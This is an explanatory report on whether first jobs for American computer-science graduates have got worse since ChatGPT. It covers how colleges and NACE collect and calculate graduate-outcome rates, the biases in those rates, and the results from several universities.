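# Have first jobs for computer-science graduates got worse since the rise of AI?

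## First destinations, graduating classes and the arrival of AI coding tools

A graduate's first destination is what they are doing some months after finishing a degree: working, studying, serving in the military or a volunteer program, looking for work, or none of these. Universities and governments in several countries collect this information every year, mostly by surveying graduates. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, these surveys have also served as evidence on whether AI is making it harder for computer-science graduates to find a first job.

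In the United States, colleges themselves collect data on graduates' first destinations, usually until about six months after the academic year ends. The University of Pennsylvania counts a student's "primary post-graduation destination" within six months, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). Carnegie Mellon University puts each graduate in the single category that best fits their main activity. Its category for work includes full-time engineering posts, part-time jobs, freelance contracts, internships and new businesses.

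The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), a body of college careers staff and recruiters, sets the common American rules for recording graduates' first destinations and pools the colleges' results into national figures. The word "first" is a little misleading. NACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a college records the latest outcome it knows of before the end of December, so a graduate who takes a job in August and has lost it by November counts as looking for work.

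### Why computing became the test case

For about fifteen years after the Great Recession, large numbers of young Americans studied computer science because it led to stable, well-paid work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026) describes an implicit promise that anyone who learned to code would be set for life. A bad year for these graduates therefore gets more attention than a bad year for philosophy graduates would.

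The nature of the work probably matters more. AI systems do well at tasks that a computer can check automatically, and a good deal of programming is like this because code either passes its tests or fails them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, bases its best-known measure mostly on self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task by how long it would take someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, rather than an engineer who already knows the project. That person is close to a junior programmer. If AI replaces anybody in software, the reasoning goes, it should replace beginners first, because a senior engineer's knowledge of one company's code and customers is harder to put into a prompt.

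Computing also has an unusually close link between degree and occupation. Software engineering has been the default job for computer-science graduates, so a change in that occupation shows up in the results for the major. History graduates go into dozens of different jobs, and an effect of AI on any one of them would disappear into the average. The link in computing has loosened somewhat. According to a LinkedIn analysis cited by the Inquirer, a smaller share of new computer-science graduates took software engineering jobs than a few years earlier.

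By September 2026, headlines were naming AI as the cause of the bad job market for new graduates, which is a stronger claim than that the market was bad. *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes a difficult market for new graduates, especially in fields like software development where AI is taking on more of the work. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports new data on which computing graduates faced a market as tough as that of a major recession.

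### Which classes came before ChatGPT and which came after

American colleges report graduates' outcomes by class. Under NACE's rules, the class of 2025 is everyone who graduated between July 1, 2024 and June 30, 2025. Colleges gather outcomes until December 31 and send them to NACE over the following winter and spring. NACE usually publishes the national results in the fall, well over a year after most of the students graduated.

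NACE announced its results for the class of 2022 in December 2023 (*Class of 2022 Employment Rate Matched Pre-Pandemic Level*, 2023) and for the class of 2023 in October 2024 (Gray, *Class of 2023*, 2024). It scheduled the class of 2024 results for fall 2025 (*First-Destination Survey Standards and Protocols*), and its timetable puts the class of 2025 results in fall 2026.

| Class | Academic year | Collection ends | National results | AI at the time |
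|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | July 2021 to June 2022 | December 2022 | December 2023 | ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of collection |
| 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | December 2023 | October 2024 | ChatGPT appeared partway through the academic year |
| 2024 | July 2023 to June 2024 | December 2024 | Fall 2025 | The whole academic year came after ChatGPT |
| 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | December 2025 | Due fall 2026 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 arrived during collection |
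| 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | December 2026 | Fall 2027, on the usual timetable | Models that can finish week-long tasks arrived during collection |

The class of 2022 had mostly settled by the time ChatGPT appeared, and the class of 2023 was the first to look for work afterwards. The class of 2025 is the latest for which American colleges have full results. Individual colleges publish before NACE does. For example, Marquette Today's *Marquette Class of 2025 posts 87% career outcomes rate* (2026) came out in March 2026.

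Data collection for the class of 2026 runs to the end of December, so only early results exist. CSUF News' *Post-graduate snapshot shows promising results* (2026) covers an October 2026 survey of spring graduates by California State University, Fullerton. NACE surveyed students before they graduated, and its *More Than Two Out of Five of College Class of 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of new graduates in all subjects had at least one job offer before graduating. Graduates averaged 0.79 offers each, about the same as the class of 2025 and well below the classes of 2022 and 2023. Final salary figures are due in summer 2027, according to NACE's *Winter 2026 Salary Survey* (2026).

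Graduation dates don't cleanly separate students who looked for work before ChatGPT from those who looked after it, because large technology companies recruit early. They typically start taking applications for summer internships a year ahead, and those internships often lead to jobs. One Carnegie Mellon student in the Inquirer's article graduated in May 2026 with an offer he had accepted the previous fall. On that timetable, a student finishing in May 2023 would have accepted a job in the fall of 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and would have secured an internship long before. The class of 2024 would have applied for internships before ChatGPT and for permanent jobs after it. The class of 2025 is the first whose whole route, from internship application to first job, falls in the ChatGPT period. A drop that was already complete in the class of 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of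 an effect of AI than the graduation date suggests.

The class of 2026 was the last to start college before ChatGPT was released, so the number of computing graduates in all these classes mostly reflects degree choices that students made without knowing about it.

Meanwhile, AI became much better at coding. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for a software task that the model is likely to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on METR's measure in January 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's latest update that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. Cotra puts the long-run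 pace at a little under two doublings a year, and extrapolating back from GPT-5 at that pace gives a time horizon of only a few minutes in late 2022. Most of the classes with published results graduated when AI tools were much weaker than today's, so a small effect on them would not mean a small effect on the class of 2027.

### Whether there was a decline, and whether AI caused it

Whether graduate outcomes appear to have declined can depend on which outcome is measured and which year the comparison starts from. For bachelor's graduates in all subjects, NACE's *Graduate Outcomes* reports that the share in full-time work fell from 57.2% for the class of 2023 to slightly under 55% for the class of 2024. Over the same year, the career outcomes rate, which counts part-time work, further study and service as well as full-time jobs, rose by about a point to 85.7%.

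The starting year matters as much. In the class of 2022, 59.1% of bachelor's graduates had full-time work, over four points more than in the class of 2024. The class of 2021, which graduated during the pandemic, had a rate of 55.3%, well under a point above the class of 2024. The class of 2022 is the obvious baseline because it was the last to graduate before ChatGPT, but it also entered what NACE's president called "an exceptionally strong labor market", and employers had planned to hire 31.6% more new graduates than the year before.

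Averages can also hold steady while the jobs underneath them change. At Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, five technology companies hired about half of the 2022 bachelor's graduates who did not go on to further study. By 2025 the biggest employers' share was below 32%. Yet nearly all the school's graduates still found a job or a further course within six months, and the typical salary of $140,000 was roughly the 2022 figure after inflation, though only about half of respondents disclosed their pay. A student who had set her heart on Google would call this a decline. The school's career outcomes rate would barely register it. (Carnegie Mellon is also one of the most selective computing schools in the country, and its graduates are probably among the last to go without work.)

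The cause is harder to establish. At the same school, the number of employers hiring graduates, including those with advanced degrees, rose from 267 in 2022 to 367 in 2025. Kevin Monahan, a senior associate dean there, gave the Inquirer three reasons: the technology giants had pulled back, the school had approached more employers, and students had widened their search by choice or necessity. AI may have caused the pullback or made students more cautious, but the school's outreach would have added employers even without AI.

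Nationally, too, people who agree that things have got worse disagree about why. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit that studies education and work, blames a "graduate glut" for much of the trouble facing young graduates in general. His institute's preliminary analysis, which runs through the class of 2025, found that job prospects had clearly deteriorated for young computer-science graduates, though they still fared better than graduates of most other majors. The Inquirer cites an influential Stanford University analysis that found early signs that young workers are losing jobs to AI, but also cites researchers who think young workers' difficulties are largely unrelated to AI.

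First jobs for computer-science graduates could have got worse even if AI had little to do with it. AI could also reduce hiring in a year when cheaper borrowing or a new wave of start-ups increased it, and the surveys would then show no decline. Identifying AI's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI, which no survey can measure.

Researchers look for a pattern that AI would cause and other factors would not. If AI is making first jobs worse, the decline should begin after the tools arrived and grow as they improved, although employers who expected AI to replace juniors might have stopped hiring them early. The decline should also be largest among graduates whose work AI does best. To check this, researchers need a measure of AI exposure, which estimates how much of the work in an occupation AI could do or speed up.

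A degree's exposure to AI is usually calculated from the tasks in the jobs it leads to. In an invented example, a programmer's job consists of four equally important tasks: writing routine code, testing it, documenting it and agreeing with a client on what to build. Each task scores 1 if AI could do it or greatly speed it up, and 0 if not. If only the client work scores 0, the occupation's average is 0.75. The degree's score is the average for the jobs its graduates take, weighted by the share of graduates in each. If 60% of computing graduates become programmers (0.75), 20% go into technical support (0.50) and 20% into teaching (0.25), the degree scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.60. Real scores are calculated the same way, with many more tasks and occupations.

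An exposure score describes what AI could do, which may differ greatly from what employers use it for. It also does not show whether AI increases or reduces hiring. If a tool doubles a junior programmer's output, a company might hire half as many juniors, or it might take on projects it could not previously afford and hire more.

Researchers can use exposure scores to compare groups by a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group that AI affects strongly and subtract the change over the same period in a group that AI affects less. For example, if full-time work fell from 70% to 60% among computing graduates and from 60% to 55% among graduates with low exposure, the estimate would be a ten-point fall minus a five-point fall, or a five-point fall. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring.

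The subtraction measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Researchers can get some evidence on that from earlier years, because a gap that was already widening before November 2022 (a pre-trend) suggests another cause. Even without a pre-trend, something other than AI could have affected the two groups differently after 2022, which is a particular problem for computing. If higher interest rates hit software companies harder than schools and hospitals, some of the five points attributed to AI would be the effect of interest rates.

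## How American colleges collect the data and calculate their rates

Outcome figures for American graduates come from college careers offices, which follow a common set of voluntary rules but depart from them in small ways that change the results. NACE's member colleges agreed on the rules in 2014. The fullest statement of them is *Standards and Protocols for the Collection and Dissemination of Graduating Students Initial Career Outcomes* (2020), which NACE revised in 2025.

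NACE does not draw a random sample of colleges. It pools results from those that choose to send them. For the class of 2024 that meant just over 360 institutions with 571,500 bachelor's graduates, or 28.9% of the national total, according to NACE's *Where did the college Class of 2024 land?*

### From the first questionnaire to the December cut-off

Each July-to-June class includes both part-time and full-time students, whether or not they have permanent permission to work in the United States. A graduate with two majors counts once in the college's total and once under each major, so someone who studied computer science and mathematics appears in the results for both.

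NACE advises colleges to send the first questionnaire before students leave campus, and then to keep contacting people who have not replied or are still looking, perhaps every month, until December 31. Its sample questionnaire asks graduates to choose one main status from eight:

- full-time work, meaning 30 hours a week or more
- part-time work
- volunteer service
- military service
- further study
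- looking for work
- planning further study but not yet enrolled
- seeking neither work nor study

Graduates with jobs then give their employer, location and job title, and their salary if they work full-time.

Marquette University's *2022-2023 Undergraduate First-Destination Survey* describes how the university collected its data. Staff sent an online survey just before graduation and emailed a second one to anyone who had not replied or was still looking for work. They used social media to find outcomes for those still missing. They also checked Marquette's enrollment records and the National Student Clearinghouse database for graduates who had not replied but had started another course. By the end of December they had outcomes for 93% of the class, up from 74% two years earlier.

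At many colleges, fewer than half of the answers come from the questionnaire. At Keene State College in New Hampshire, 195 of the 605 graduates in the class of 2023, or 32%, completed the online survey (Hurlburt, 2024, *First Destination Survey Report*). Phone calls, social media and enrollment records supplied answers for another 41%, bringing the knowledge rate to 73%.

NACE permits all of these sources. A college may also take information from employers, faculty, parents, fellow graduates or LinkedIn, though NACE asks staff to confirm what they find with the graduate. NACE therefore uses the term "knowledge rate" rather than "response rate". It recommends a rate of at least 65%, which it chose because even colleges with no experience of such surveys could reach it. Reaching 65% does not guarantee that the results are statistically reliable, and most colleges probably fall short of it.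 Azra Causevic, a careers specialist at Western Governors University, cites an average of 55.8% for bachelor's graduates in the class of 2023 in an article on the ethics of these data for the Journal of Student Affairs Inquiry, Improvement, and Impact's *Career Preparation and Outcomes* (2025).

The usual phrase "within six months of graduation" is accurate only for students who finish in late spring. NACE's December deadline applies to the whole class, so a member of the class of 2025 who finished in August 2024 had about sixteen months to find a job, while a May 2025 graduate had about seven. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Career Outcomes survey* avoids this problem by running three rounds, each of which opens a month before a graduation date and closes six months after it. Other colleges wait longer. Washington College's *First Destinations Summary for the Class of 2024* uses nine months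 of follow-up, and UT Austin School of Information's *2025 Final Destination Survey* gives outcomes from the first year after graduation. Graduates who have longer to look are more likely to have found something, so two colleges' rates can differ solely because of the length of follow-up.

### One class, several rates

In a hypothetical class of 400, the college knows by the cut-off what 260 graduates are doing: 143 work full-time, 13 work part-time, 78 are in further study, 21 are looking for work, and 5 are seeking neither work nor study. It has no information about the other 140.

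The knowledge rate is 260 divided by 400, or 65%. For the career outcomes rate, the college adds up everyone in work, study, military service or volunteering, which gives 234, and divides by the number of known outcomes. Colleges differ on how to treat the five graduates who are not looking for anything. NACE's *Timeline for Class of 2025 First-Destination* has the current formula, which leaves them out of the denominator and gives 234 divided by 255, or 91.8%. The UT Austin School of Information leaves them out too. Baldwin Wallace University's *First Destination Report* (2024) keeps them in, which would give the invented class a rate of 234 divided by 260, or 90%. Truman State University's *Career Outcomes Report by Undergraduate Major FY23* counts graduates with no plans to look for work in the next six months as successes, which would give 239 divided by 260, or 91.9%.

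| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge rate | 260 ÷ 400 | 65% |
| Career outcomes rate, people not seeking kept in the denominator | 234 ÷ 260 | 90% |
| Career outcomes rate, people not seeking left out | 234 ÷ 255 | 91.8% |
| Career outcomes rate, people not seeking treated as successes | 239 ÷ 260 | 91.9% |
| Full-time work, study or service, as a share of known outcomes | 221 ÷ 260 | 85% |
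| Full-time employment rate, as a share of known outcomes | 143 ÷ 260 | 55% |
| Full-time employment rate, as a share of those working or looking for work | 143 ÷ 177 | 80.8% |
| Unemployment rate | 21 ÷ 177 | 11.9% |

The three career outcomes rates differ by under two points, but the choice between them matters more in a bad year. NACE has a fair reason for leaving out graduates who are not looking for work: some are ill or caring for a child or relative, which is hardly a failure of the college's careers service. But some have stopped looking because they have given up. If 5 of the 21 job-seekers in the invented class did so, the career outcomes rate under NACE's formula would rise from 91.8% to 93.6% without anyone finding a job. Under Baldwin Wallace's method, it would stay at 90%.

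The larger differences in the table come from part-time work and further study. Truman State publishes a second, stricter rate that drops part-time workers and people not looking, which is the 85% in the table. Marquette calculates a similar rate, which it calls "fully engaged". The same 143 people have a full-time employment rate of 55%, or 80.8% if everyone in further study is left out. The unemployment rate also leaves out people in further study. So a college could truthfully report that 90% of its graduates had succeeded even though nearly one in eight of those in the labor market had no job.

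### The graduates nobody hears from

All of these rates except the knowledge rate exclude the 140 graduates whose outcomes the college does not know. The worst and best cases show how much those graduates could matter. If all 140 failed to find work or a course, the career outcomes rate for the whole class would be 234 divided by 400, or 58.5%. If all 140 succeeded, it would be 374 divided by 400, or 93.5%. Both figures keep the five people who are not looking in the denominator. The published 90% is near the top of that range.

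Neither extreme is likely, but the range is 35 points wide because the outcomes of 35% of the class are unknown. At a college with Marquette's 93% coverage, the range would be only seven points. At a typical college, the bounds alone can't show whether a rate fell by two points or three.

Baldwin Wallace University's *First Destination Report* for the class of 2023 recorded successful outcomes for 401 of 593 graduates. The class of 2024 was larger, with 620 graduates, but had only 364 known successes. The career outcomes rate still rose from 95% to 97%, because the knowledge rate fell from 71% to 60%. The class of 2024 may have done better, or more of its unsuccessful graduates may have failed to answer.

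That second possibility is non-response bias. Its size depends on how many people are missing and on how different they are from the people who answered, as HESA's *Sampling error and non-response error* explains (HESA collects statistics on British universities). As a formula:

bias = share unknown × (success rate among the known − success rate among the unknown)

Suppose 75% of the graduates in the invented class whose outcomes are unknown had succeeded, compared with 90% of those whose outcomes are known. Because the unknown group is 35% of the class, the bias would be 0.35 × 15, or about five points, and the true rate would be just under 85%. A higher response rate does not necessarily reduce the bias, because the remaining non-repliers may differ more from the rest of the class.

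Paschal (2014), in *Accuracy in Student Placement Data*, simulated how large the error could get in a class of 300 engineering students at Vanderbilt University. Of the 195 who wanted jobs in industry, 75% had one. When students without jobs answered half as often as students with them, the survey showed a job rate of about 85%. When none of the students without jobs answered, the survey showed 100%, and the overall response rate was still 84%. Paschal suggests that students without jobs may not reply because they don't want to report what feels like a failure, or because the habits that kept them from getting a job, such as missing appointments and putting things off, also keep them from filling in a form.

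A bias that inflated every year's rate by a similar amount would have little effect on whether outcomes appear to have declined, but a bias that grows in bad years could hide a decline. Suppose the next invented class also has 140 unknowns and a published rate of 90%, but only 60% of the unknown graduates succeeded this time. The true rate would have fallen by about five points, while the published rate would not have changed. Subtracting one major's change from another's may not cancel the bias either, because, as Causevic notes, colleges tend to know more about graduates in business and engineering than about those in other fields.

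### LinkedIn searches and other one-sided sources

Colleges fill gaps in their data with sources that mostly reveal good outcomes. Staff who search LinkedIn for a missing graduate are looking for a current job. They count the graduate as employed if they find one, and otherwise leave the outcome as unknown and exclude the graduate from the calculation. Few people update their profiles to say they are out of work, and Causevic points out that staff have little guidance on how to handle those who do. Enrollment records can likewise show that a missing graduate is in further study, but never that they are unemployed.

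If the college in the example finds 40 of its 140 missing graduates on LinkedIn, all in work, its knowledge rate rises from 65% to 75% and its career outcomes rate rises from 90% to 91.3%. The higher knowledge rate makes the data look better, but nobody's circumstances have changed, and every graduate who is out of work and did not reply is still missing.

The LinkedIn information may be wrong, too. In *Career Outcomes Data From Social Media*, Makela and Hoff (2019) compared social media data with survey answers to five employment questions for 3,094 recent graduates. The two sources agreed in only 67% to 76% of comparisons. The social media data also underrepresented international students and graduates with low grades, according to Causevic's account of the study.

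Staff decisions can shift the figures further. Under NACE's rules, a graduate who was looking for work at commencement and never replied again still counts as looking. Causevic describes colleges that relabel such graduates as "no response", which removes them from the denominator of the career outcomes rate. If the invented college did this to 12 of its 21 job-seekers, its career outcomes rate would rise to 94.4%, while its knowledge rate would fall only to 62%. Some colleges also continue to record a graduate as employed after learning that the job has ended, although NACE advises them to use the latest known outcome.

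Careers offices have little incentive to fix these problems. Colleges that require students to complete the survey to take part in commencement often get replies from over 80% of the class, Causevic writes, but they report lower success rates because many students have not settled their plans by then. Colleges that wait four to six months get fewer replies but report higher success rates.

### A test against wage records

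In *Using State Workforce Data to Report Graduate Outcomes* (2021), Matt Bryant, a higher-education consultant, compared Western Washington University's published results for two graduating classes with the wage records that employers had reported to Washington State for the same classes. The university had drawn its results from a survey supplemented with LinkedIn searches.

| | Class of 2015, survey and LinkedIn | Class of 2015, wage records | Class of 2016, survey and LinkedIn | Class of 2016, wage records |
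|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of class covered | 42.7% | 93.4% | 45.2% | 92.3% |
| In work | 82.7% | 75.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| In further study | 11.9% | 12.0% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Neither | 5.4% | 12.8% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Average salary | $38,732 | $29,782 | $43,570 | $30,083 |

The survey method overstated employment by 7.5 percentage points in both years. The two methods found almost the same share of graduates in further study, but the wage-record method found two to three times as many who were neither working nor studying. The survey's salary figures were even less reliable. The average for the class of 2016 came from 100 people, about 3% of the class.

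The wage records leave out federal employees and the self-employed, so Bryant scaled the employment figures up by 14.5% to match those workers' share of the state's workforce. Without that adjustment, the employment rate would have been only about 66%. New graduates are probably self-employed less often than older workers. If so, the adjustment was too large and the survey's error was more than 7.5 points. On the other hand, a graduate who had moved to a job in Oregon but still had a Washington address on file would have been counted as jobless.

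Timing also accounts for some of the gap. Western Washington ran its survey nine to twelve months after graduation, whereas Bryant measured employment at around six months. But Western Washington also had an alumni survey, which reached people one to two years after graduation and got a better response. It found employment rates 5% to 9% lower than the first-destination survey did, which is hard to explain by timing because those graduates had had longer to find work.

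The 7.5-point figure comes from one public university about a decade ago, with all subjects combined, so it isn't a reliable correction for a computing department's results today. But the finding makes it likely that colleges with low knowledge rates and heavy use of LinkedIn report outcomes several points too good.

### Further study as a refuge

Graduates who can't find a good job can often stay in education, and a career outcomes rate counts a place on a master's course the same as a full-time job. NACE's standards include graduates who haven't started a program yet, as long as they have been accepted and plan to enroll.

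Suppose that hiring weakens and 20 members of the invented class who would have taken full-time jobs begin master's degrees instead. The career outcomes rate stays at 90%, but the full-time employment rate falls from 55% to 47.3%. The unemployment rate rises from 11.9% to 13.4% because the same 21 people looking for work are divided by a smaller labor force.

Keene State's figures moved in this direction between the classes of 2022 and 2023. The share in work fell from 77.9% to 75.6%, while the share in further study rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. Among those in work, the full-time share fell from 90% to 87%. Multiplying the share in work by the full-time share suggests that full-time employment fell by about four points, while the college's overall success rate fell by two. The numbers are small (two points is about nine people), and there is no way to tell whether any of the additional students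 in further study would have preferred a job.

At some colleges, graduates in further study make up a large part of the headline rate. Marquette University's *Marquette Class of 2025 posts 87% career outcomes rate within six months* (2026) reports that 53% of graduates were in full-time jobs and 26% in full-time study. Nationally, as the previous section described, the career outcomes rate for bachelor's graduates rose between the classes of 2023 and 2024 while full-time employment fell. NACE's *Outcomes Rates Nudge Up for Class of 2024 Bachelor's, Master's Graduates* reports that the career outcomes rate rose in 19 of 30 disciplines.

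Graduates who go on to a master's degree still have to look for work eventually. NACE's career outcomes rate for master's graduates fell from 90.2% for the class of 2022 to 89.4% for 2023 and 88.5% for 2024. The fall is consistent with people delaying their job search and then facing a weak market, but a weaker market for master's graduates in general would produce the same numbers.

### What the categories leave out

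A computer-science graduate who writes software for a bank and one who works 30 hours a week in a coffee shop both count as employed full-time. NACE does not ask colleges to judge whether a job fits the degree, because it considers this subjective and believes colleges should respect graduates' choices. Some colleges add their own question about it, which NACE allows. NACE's categories also let colleges report temporary contracts, freelance work and internships separately from other employment.

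Many graduates don't disclose their salaries, the obvious measure of job quality. At the UT Austin School of Information, only 12 of the 86 employed graduates in the 2025 results disclosed a salary, and the school warns readers not to treat the figures as typical.

Colleges' figures may also include job offers that were later withdrawn. A student who reports an accepted job in May, loses the offer in July and ignores later emails will probably still be counted as employed. American law schools have a stricter rule. NALP (2025), the association for legal careers, instructed them to count members of the class of 2025 as employed only if they had started work by March 16, 2026, and to put graduates with a later start date in a separate category. NACE's 2020 standards have no such test, so a first-destination survey can miss a wave of canceled or postponed offers unless graduates report it.

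Colleges also don't have to track graduates after December. In the published results, a programmer laid off in January still counts as employed, and one who finds a first job that month still counts as unemployed.

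## What American college surveys show for computing graduates

Before the pandemic, computing graduates had some of the best first-destination results in the United States. In the class of 2019, 71.4% of those with a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences had a standard full-time job, compared with 55.3% across all subjects, according to NACE's *First Destinations for the College Class of 2019* (2021). Standard jobs exclude temporary contracts, freelance work, internships and graduates' own businesses. Only 9.9% of computing graduates went on to further study, about half the share for all subjects, and 11.5% were still looking for a job or a course, compared with 13.8% across all subjects. The results had also improved since the class of 2018, in which about 69% of computing graduates had standard full-time jobs and over 13% were still looking.

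NACE's articles on later classes give employment rates for all subjects combined, and their only separate figures for computing are for pay. NACE's results by subject are in an online dashboard.

| Class | Full-time work, all subjects | Career outcomes rate, all subjects | Average starting salary, computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.7% | 86.0% | $76,986 |
| 2020 | 53.6% | 82.4% | About $81,000 |
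| 2021 | 55.3% | 84.1% | $81,202 |
| 2022 | 59.1% | 86.0% | – |
| 2023 | 57.2% | 84.8% | $91,411 |
| 2024 | Just under 55% | 85.7% | $88,907 |

The class of 2020 had the lowest career outcomes rate in the survey's history, according to NACE's *Outcomes Rate for Class of 2022 Bachelor's Grads Returned to Pre-Pandemic Levels*. Compared with that class, the class of 2024 had a career outcomes rate more than three percentage points higher, but the share in full-time work was only about one point higher.

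Further study accounts for most of that difference. According to NACE, 60.3% of the class of 2024 had a job of any kind, down from 64.6% of the class of 2019. About 5% of each class worked part-time. Because the career outcomes rate was almost the same for both classes, the share in further study or service must have risen from about 20% to 24% or 25%.

The mix of colleges also changes from year to year. For the class of 2022, NACE had results from 344 colleges with 594,000 bachelor's graduates. NACE's *First-Destination Survey Class of 2023* covered more colleges (356) but only 553,000 bachelor's graduates, so some large universities had probably dropped out. In the class of 2019, 53.6% of graduates from the largest universities had standard full-time jobs, compared with 61.3% from the smallest colleges. Losing large universities would therefore push the national rate up and hide part of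 any fall between 2022 and 2023.

### Starting salaries

Pay for computing graduates kept rising through the class of 2023, then fell by 2.7% for the class of 2024. These figures are salaries reported by graduates, not employers' projections. *Average Starting Salary for Class of 2024 Shows Mild Gain* (Gray, 2025) reports that over the same year average pay for all subjects rose by 2.2% to $65,677 and pay for business graduates rose by 3.1%. Pay for mathematics and statistics graduates fell by 1.7%. Computing was still the best-paid subject, but its lead over the average narrowed from 42% to 35%.

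Starting pay for computing graduates with master's degrees kept rising for a year longer than the layoffs at technology companies might suggest. Their average starting salary rose by 7.8% to $114,144 for the class of 2023, after a 3% rise the year before, according to NACE's *Summer 2024 Salary Survey* (2024). If pay weakened at all, it was for the class of 2024, whose final academic year began after ChatGPT's release.

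However, a fall of 2.7% is small for data of this kind. NACE had salaries for just over 70,000 bachelor's graduates in the class of 2024, about one in eight of those its survey covered. Its publications also differ by more than 2.7% on the average salary for the class of 2022. One gives $61,869 for all subjects, while the 7.1% rise that Gray reports for the following class implies about $60,000.

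### Fields more and less exposed to AI

The Economist compared subjects by their exposure to AI in *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?*, published on May 14, 2026. Between the classes of 2022 and 2024, the share of graduates in full-time work fell by 6.6 percentage points in the fifth of fields most exposed to AI and by 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth, a difference of 5.1 points.

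This difference-in-differences estimate is better evidence about AI than a falling rate in computing alone, but it could also reflect something else that hurt the exposed fields more. For example, hiring in those fields may swing more widely. Between the classes of 2018 and 2019, the share of computing graduates in standard full-time jobs rose by 2.2 points, while full-time work across all subjects rose by one point. The share rose by 0.2 points for English graduates and fell slightly for history graduates. If computing gains more than other subjects in good years, it should also lose more when hiring falls from a peak, and the estimate starts from 2022, an unusually good year. A single year's change is weak evidence for this explanation. Running the same comparison over several classes before 2022 would test it properly.

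The 5.1-point figure also covers a group of fields, of which computing would be only one. It measures full-time work, so a graduate who chose a master's degree over a job lowers the rate as much as one who found no work.

For the most exposed fields, The Economist extended the series by a year using data from 13 universities, and the full-time rate fell from nearly 70% to 55% by the class of 2025. That is a much bigger fall than in the main comparison. If the starting figure is for the class of 2022, a fall of 6.6 points would have brought the rate to about 63% by 2024. The rate would then have dropped about eight more points in a single year, and this steepest part of the decline would coincide with the switch from the larger sample to the smaller one.

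The sample of thirteen universities is small compared with the 363 that sent NACE results for the class of 2024. It is also self-selected, because it could include only universities whose 2025 results were already available. It's hard to know which way this biases the result. Universities with good news may publish sooner, which would make the true fall larger than the one in the sample. But one or two bad results can strongly affect the average of so small a group. If all thirteen universities were the same size, and twelve had a fall of five points while the other had a fall of 24, the average fall would be 6.5 points, and more than a quarter of it would come from one university. The University of Georgia's computer science graduates did have a fall of 24 points between the classes of 2022 and 2025.

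### High placement rates with fewer graduates in work

The computer science department at the University of Maryland has around a thousand graduates a year. The share in work fell from 84.7% for the class of 2023 to 80.5% for 2024 and 78.5% for 2025. The headlines of the department's last three announcements give a "job placement rate" that also includes people in further study: *UMD Computer Science Graduates Secure 96% Job Placement Rate* for 2023, *UMD Computer Science Graduates Report 93% Job Placement Rate* for 2024 and *UMD Computer Science Graduates Report 95% Job Placement Rate* for 2025. That rate rose in 2025 only because the share in further study rose from 12.4% to 16.2%.

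The number of Maryland graduates known to be working rose from about 476 to about 711 in those two years, even though the share in work fell. Some of that increase arose because outcomes were known for a larger share of the class. Employers were taking on more Maryland graduates, but the class grew faster, from 840 to 1,188.

Michigan State University's *Computer Science & Computational Data Science Three Year Data Set* shows a similar pattern. Between the classes of 2023 and 2025, the share of graduates working fell from 77.0% to 72.3% and the share in further study rose from 16.3% to 20.5%, while the share still looking barely changed, from 6.3% to 6.8%. In the class of 2024, 9.1% were still looking and only 31 graduates went on to further study, compared with 60 in the class of 2025. Among graduates who were either working or looking, unemployment rose from 7.6% for the class of 2023 to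 10.5% for 2024, then fell to 8.7% for 2025.

The University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Destination Report* for the class of 2025, which covers computer science and informatics, showed 41% of undergraduates working and 32% continuing their education. Two years earlier, the figures were 52% and 21%. The rise in further study offset the fall in work, so a rate combining the two would be 73% in both years. Another 16% of the class of 2025 were looking for work, which makes an unemployment rate of about 28% among those working or looking.

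Some of these students may have wanted a master's degree all along. UMass Amherst partly attributes the increase to a scholarship program that helped many of its graduates stay on. But it mentioned the same program in its report on the class of 2023, so the scholarships explain the increase only if they became more generous or more popular. A master's degree did not offer much protection from the job market either. Of the 326 students who completed one there in 2025, 27% were looking for work.

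### Sharp falls at Georgia and James Madison

The University of Georgia counts full-time jobs separately from internships and part-time work. Its *Class of 2022 Career Outcomes* shows that 83% of computer science graduates with known outcomes had full-time jobs. That share fell to 64% in *Class of 2024 Career Outcomes* and 60% in *Class of 2025 Career Outcomes*. The share still looking for work rose from 6% for the class of 2022 to 15% for the class of 2025.

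Under NACE's formula, Georgia's career outcomes rate would have fallen nine points, from 94% to 85%, while the share of graduates in full-time work fell 24 points. The 15-point difference arises because the formula also counts further study, internships and part-time jobs as successes. Further study rose from 7% to 16% of known outcomes, and internships and part-time jobs together rose from 3% to 9%. Among graduates working or looking for work, unemployment nearly tripled, from 6% to 18%.

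Missing graduates could account for some of the fall, because Georgia's knowledge rate dropped from 73% to 64%, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Even if all 141 missing members of the class of 2025 had full-time jobs, only 74% of the whole class would have had one. The 2022 figure would also have to be at least nine points too high for there to have been no fall.

Job outcomes for computer science graduates also worsened sharply and then partly recovered at James Madison University, a public university in Virginia. The university's *First Destination Career Outcomes Report Class of 2021* (2022) shows that 91.8% of that year's computer science graduates were employed and 2.3% were still looking for work. In the *Class of 2023* report (2024), 78.4% were employed and 10.8% were looking. The share looking reached 18.6% in the *Class of 2024* report (2025), four times the figure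 for the university as a whole, and then fell to 8.0% in the *Class of 2025* report (2026).

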